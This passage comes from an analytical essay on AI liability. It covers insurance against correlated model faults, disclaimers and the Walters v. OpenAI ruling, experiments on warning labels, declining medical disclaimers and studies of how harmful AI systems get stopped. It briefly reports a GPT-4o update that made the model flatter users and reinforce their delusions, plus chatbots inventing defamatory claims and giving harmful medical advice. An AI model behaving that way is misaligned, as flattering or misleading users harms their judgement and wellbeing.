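AI companies keep better records than operating theatres did in 1985, since an agent can log every action. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to see how much customers use AI and whether the customers' controls are running. Insurers could also pool failure rates, which would reveal less to criminals than details of a hack would. Insurers have often preferred to keep such data private, though it would lose much of its value within months as models change.

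### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance depends on accidents happening to different customers at different times. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120, and $130 million in premiums would fail to cover the claims less than once in 500 years.

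Suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and the only risk is a 1 percent chance each year that the model develops a fault that hurts every one of them. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $10 billion at once, which is 77 years of premiums. Holding that much in reserve would cost far more than the 30 percent in the earlier example, and most insurers would rather not sell the policy.

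The real market lies between these extremes but is closer to the second. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for more than 80 percent of business use. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering, noticed that the model was reinforcing users' delusions, and reversed the update within about a week. Otherwise unrelated customers, such as a hospital, a bank and a school, could all have received the same fault on the same day. Damage can also multiply within a single customer's business. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system on a production line that passes a whole defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims.

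Insurers can reduce this risk by rewarding customers who keep a second provider's model ready, as many developers already do. The backup helps most when a model stops working, because the software detects the failure and switches over. It helps much less when the model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody may notice for weeks.

For now, insurers mostly keep their limits low and exclude failures that start with the model provider. They need detailed logs to prove where a fault began, so the exclusion gives customers' engineers a reason to build this logging. But it also removes the insurer's reason to care about the model. AIUC-1 contains no controls for model providers, and the providers' contracts cap their liability. The model provider is best placed to fix a shared fault, but it can therefore face very little pressure from other companies' insurance.

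Governments have stepped in when insurers refused similar risks. In 1957, the United States limited the liability of nuclear plants and backed it with public funds, and it has shared the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers since 2002. Allen proposes a similar backstop for AI disasters, which would cover damage above an amount that the industry pays first. If that amount were low, insurers would have less reason to inspect AI systems for safety, because taxpayers would cover most of the damage.

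After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, came to reward good results with lower premiums. Each operator had a reason to care about the others' mistakes, because it would help pay for them. Trout and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar mutual for the leading AI developers. There are few enough developers to organize one, but they would have to open their safety records to direct rivals, whereas electricity companies in different regions seldom competed for the same customers.

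## Why firms disclaim, restrict or withdraw

Insurance is one of several costs a company weighs when deciding how to respond to a legal remedy. The company from the earlier examples causes 20 serious injuries a year, each doing $5 million of harm. One claim in ten succeeds, so it expects to pay $10 million a year.

Suppose a disclaimer costs $0.1 million and defeats 60 percent of the claims that would otherwise succeed. Closing the product to minors costs $8 million in profit and prevents 80 percent of the injuries. A redesign costs $30 million a year and halves the injuries. Withdrawing the product gives up its entire $60 million profit. The table shows the cost of each response plus the damages the company would still expect to pay.

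| What the company faces | Carry on | Disclaimer | Close to minors | Redesign | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages, one claim in ten succeeds | $10m | $4.1m | $10m | $35m | $60m |
| Damages, every claim succeeds unless a disclaimer defeats it | $100m | $40.1m | $28m | $80m | $60m |
| Order with a test on conversations with minors | Contempt | Contempt | $10m | $35m | $60m |
| Order with a test on all conversations | Contempt | Contempt | Contempt | $35m | $60m |
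| Suspension until the company proves a redesign | $60m | $60m | $60m | $35m | $60m |
| Injuries a year while the product is on sale | 20 | 20 | 4 | 10 | None |

When the remedy is damages, the disclaimer is the cheapest option, at $4.1 million. Larger awards would favour closing the product to minors, which becomes cheaper than the disclaimer once expected liability passes about $40 million. Liability reaches that level when four in ten injuries lead to payment. Larger awards would not favour the redesign, because here the disclaimer removes more liability for a three-hundredth of the price. Where disclaimers have no legal effect, as with contract terms under the EU's new directive, closing to minors and carrying on both cost $10 million, so any rise in liability favours closing.

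If an order requires an AI system to pass a test, the company cannot comply by adding a disclaimer, because a line of text under the chat window does not change the answers that the testers score. If the test covers only minors, the company can comply by blocking them, provided its age checks work. If the test covers everyone, the company has to redesign the system or withdraw it. A fine for a past breach does not affect the choice, because the company owes the same amount whichever option it picks.

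During a suspension, the company loses all profit from the product until it proves that it has fixed the problem. The redesign costs $30 million and leaves $5 million of liability, so it is more profitable than withdrawal only if the product earns more than about $35 million a year. That threshold rises to about $41 million if the product is off the market for 60 days while engineers work. Cruise earned little from fares and was well below any such threshold.

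Uncertainty about the authority's decision can matter more than the delay. Suppose the company must spend the $30 million before it learns whether the authority will accept the fix. Acceptance is worth $55 million (the $60 million profit less the remaining liability), so the company should go ahead only if it thinks acceptance is more than about 55 percent likely. An authority can therefore make a redesign more likely by publishing its conditions, without imposing a heavier penalty.

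These figures are all the company's own costs. Closing the product to minors prevents $80 million of harm for $8 million in lost profit, a gain of $72 million before counting what the product was worth to teenagers. The redesign prevents $50 million of harm for $30 million, a gain of $20 million. Closing is better for society only if teenagers valued the product at less than $52 million a year beyond what they paid, or $52 each if there were a million teenage users.

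### A disclaimer that worked in court

The 60 percent in the example is invented. The number of claims a real disclaimer defeats depends on the harm and on who read the warning, as *Walters v. OpenAI* illustrates. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a false allegation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

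Riehl was unlikely to believe the allegation because he sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings about invented answers, and knew that this version of ChatGPT had no data from after the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he knew the allegation was false, according to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. The court refused to dismiss the case at the start and gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. OpenAI won only on 19 May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence. The example's $0.1 million leaves out the legal costs of a case like this.

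Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. First, under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have done so, partly because ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be wrong (quoted in MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had argued that releasing a system known to invent claims was careless in itself, but Cason thought this would amount to strict liability, and she counted OpenAI's warnings as evidence of care. Third, Walters had no damages to recover.

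Walters had not agreed to any terms and was not the person OpenAI had warned. The disclaimer helped OpenAI by affecting how the reader understood the answer, so it might not have helped with a different reader. If an employer had asked ChatGPT about Walters, taken the allegation as fact and refused him a job, Walters would have suffered a real loss. OpenAI could still have argued that it had taken reasonable care, but its other two defences would have been much weaker.

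Disclaimers are also less useful when a product injures the person who uses it. The Third Restatement of Torts advises that a warning generally does not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design if a significant risk would remain. Character.AI reminded users that its characters' words were made up, but the judge in the Garcia case still let the main claims proceed. A warning also needs to reach the user at the right point. Air Canada's website had a correct page about bereavement fares, but the tribunal saw no reason why Jake Moffatt should have known to trust that page over the chatbot.

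### Whether warnings change what people do

A court asks what a reasonable reader would have understood. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a separate question, whether a warning changes how real users behave, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, by having 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified.

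Participants saw either no label or a permanent banner with one of three messages. The mildest stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A stronger one added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The mildest label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small shift. They did not reliably make people less sure that they had been right, or more willing to make amends.

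The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. For the strongest warning, their results rule out a benefit of that size on willingness to make amends, but not on people's certainty that they were right, where the benefit could be as large as 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested only one conversation per person, so they could not tell whether people learn to discount a flattering chatbot over months of use.

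Other experiments have had conflicting results. In a preregistered experiment by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways to help people judge when to follow a language model. On questions from a law school admission test, only a fixed disclaimer significantly improved their judgement, making them less likely to follow bad advice or to ignore good advice. None of the methods helped on a different kind of task.

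Part of the explanation may be whether users can check the answer. They can rework a logic question if they doubt a chatbot's answer, but they cannot look up who was right in a quarrel with a friend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did not test warnings, but its results are consistent with this. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time. A disclaimer gives users a general reason for doubt but does not identify which answers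 are wrong.

Putting the doubt inside the answer seems to work better than a banner. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but…", people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while adding explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Both changes alter what the system writes, so they are small redesigns rather than disclaimers. They also require more engineering than a banner, because a system that expressed doubt at random would be no more useful than a banner.

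Even a weak warning can be worth adding. In the example, a $0.1 million disclaimer that prevented one injury in fifty would avoid $2 million of harm. But it also removes $6 million of the company's $10 million in expected liability, which leaves the company much less reason to pay for anything better.

### Why medical disclaimers are disappearing

AI developers seem to have dropped many disclaimers from medical answers, even though by these numbers a company should never give up a cheap one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested several generations of models on medical questions and images. It found a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor, in 26.3 percent of text answers from 2022 models and 0.97 percent from 2025 models.

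The measured decline in disclaimers depends partly on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, while *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* did, and found a disclaimer or a referral in 99 percent of answers. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted disclaimers and referrals separately. They wrote 19 fictional mental health cases, each in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. About 85 percent of the answers advised seeing a professional, but only 11 percent contained an AI or medical disclaimer. Many models gave clinicians a detailed consultation and everyone else simpler, more cautious advice.

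Models therefore often send people to a professional without describing their own limits. The referral is probably more useful, because it tells a worried person what to do next. Flathers and colleagues questioned the models directly, without the instructions that companies add in their apps. An app may also show a warning under the chat window, outside the answer.

Disclaimers also appear inconsistently. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* examined answers about back pain and found health disclaimers in 83 percent of the 250 text answers but only 28 percent of the 50 about images. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested ten fictional eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1's disclaimers did not noticeably cluster in the cases with the most potentially harmful answers. Ten cases is a small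 sample, but if the pattern holds, the disclaimers would not help a patient tell a safe answer from a dangerous one.

Developers may consider disclaimers less necessary as their models improve. Morton reported in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that the Stanford group disagrees, because it thinks even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. Developers also have a commercial motive. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that removing the warnings makes people worry less about bad advice and use the product more.

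In the example, the disclaimer saves the company $5.9 million a year, net of its cost. If a warning in every answer cut the product's $60 million profit by a tenth, the $6 million loss would exceed that saving. A warning in the terms of use would not reduce sales. But Cason relied on warnings that Riehl had seen, so a company that moves its disclaimers out of the conversation may weaken its defence.

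### Counting what companies do

The example assumes a company that calculates its costs, but real companies may respond differently. Three studies have coded large numbers of cases, each measuring something slightly different.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines responses to 1,060 incidents that AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI controversies, received before December 2024. The researchers read 200 of them closely to identify ten kinds of response, which they grouped under four aims, and used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the rest. In 54 percent of incidents someone acknowledged the harm, usually through a company statement, and in 47 percent someone tried to establish responsibility through an investigation or lawsuit. Only 15 percent brought a remedy, meaning a punishment or compensation. What the researchers call reform, a category that overlaps with the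 others, followed in 28 percent.

The 28 percent figure for reform includes more than redesigns. Companies changed a system's design in 10.6 percent of incidents and ended a product or feature in 4.4 percent, and a law or policy changed in 7.5 percent. These add up to at most 22.5 percent, so the 28 percent must also include the separate category of removed content and recalled products, at 11.4 percent. Taking down one offensive image would then count as reform. Restrictions have no category of their own. For instance, when the video company Synthesia limited some content to verified business customers, Xiao and colleagues counted it as a policy change.

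The coding also introduces error. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human coders on 87 percent of actions in a check of 200 incidents, which is good for common responses but less reassuring for rare ones. If the model wrongly recorded a discontinued product in 5 percent of the incidents that had none, it would produce about 51 false cases, more than the 47 it found.

Pi and colleagues studied fewer cases in more depth, reconstructing 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of whoever built or used an AI system. Companies and governments usually resisted at first. Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, argued that discrimination law for employers did not apply to it because its customers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected the argument. Amazon appealed a French fine over the monitoring of its workers and continued the disputed practice during the appeal. Firms can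 therefore also contest a remedy, an option the example leaves out, and delay makes that option more valuable.

The researchers classified 16 of the 43 disputes as ending with someone abandoning the system and only 5 as ending with a technical repair. Seven of the 16 ended within the year they began. Pi and colleagues attribute quick results partly to the availability of an alternative. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades, and used teachers' assessments instead. An American eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot Tessa in 2023 after users reported harmful advice. When an older method can do the job, withdrawal costs far less than the $60 million in the earlier table.

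Withdrawal does not always improve safety. Apple abandoned a plan to scan customers' photos for child abuse images after privacy advocates objected, which protected users' privacy but gave up a way to detect abuse. A firm can also bring back an abandoned system under another name.

In this sample, 37 percent of systems were abandoned, more than eight times the share of discontinued products that Xiao and colleagues found. The main reason is probably that Pi and colleagues drew many of their candidate cases from two earlier studies of discontinued systems. Their sample is suited to studying how disputes unfold, but not how often they end in a particular way.

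### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez asked whether anything stopped the system while it was doing harm. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, another public collection, and had two AI models from rival companies code each report independently. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system.

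| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| The company or another private organization | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |

Courts and agencies account for 99 stops, about one incident in twelve. Of the 41 court-ordered stops, 28 were based on public law, such as constitutional or human rights claims, and only 13 on private claims such as tort. That fits the example, in which a damages award never forces a company to stop.

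The 80 percent includes cases that led to changes afterwards, because Perez did not count a patch, withdrawal or lawsuit as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case counts as having no stop.

Perez also coded why nothing had stopped the 972 systems. In 340 cases, somebody could have used an existing power or switch but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing. Deepfakes and similar content account for much of the 506 because he treated them as a gap in the law, even though no filter can reliably catch them in advance.

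The balance was reversed for physical harms, where 51 gaps, or 80 percent, were technical. Eighteen of the 51 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Even if a judge had the power to stop such a chatbot, engineers would still need to build a way to detect the danger during the conversation.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled many of the disagreements himself. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, choosing mostly difficult ones, and changed five. The large gap between stopped and unstopped systems would remain despite errors on this scale, but the finer divisions might not.

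### Whether the law caused the change

All three studies depend on public reports, which seldom include faults that companies fix quietly. A company that announces a fix gets credit whether or not the fix works. The studies also miss deterrence, because an accident that never happens produces no incident to code. A remedy could therefore deter many companies and hardly show up in these databases.

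The totals also don't show whether a legal remedy caused a change. Xiao and colleagues counted lawsuits in 176 incidents and redesigns in 112. If lawsuits made no difference, about 19 of the 176 would have involved a redesign. A much higher number would suggest a connection, but not necessarily that lawsuits caused the redesigns, because people probably sue over the worst faults, which companies have other reasons to fix. News coverage, a proposed law and a lawsuit often come within weeks of one another, as they did for Character.AI. A company may also change a product because users have left or a better model has become available, and then describe the change as a safety measure.

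A stronger study would record the date of each event and follow similar products, only some of which faced a remedy. Researchers could then compare how often each group was redesigned and test whether the redesigns reduced harm. Galasso and Luo were able to do something like this for medical implants because patents are dated and public. No equivalent record exists for changes to AI models. Meta's ads come closest to allowing such a comparison, since only housing ads had a court-approved target, but the outside test of employment and credit ads used a single ad.
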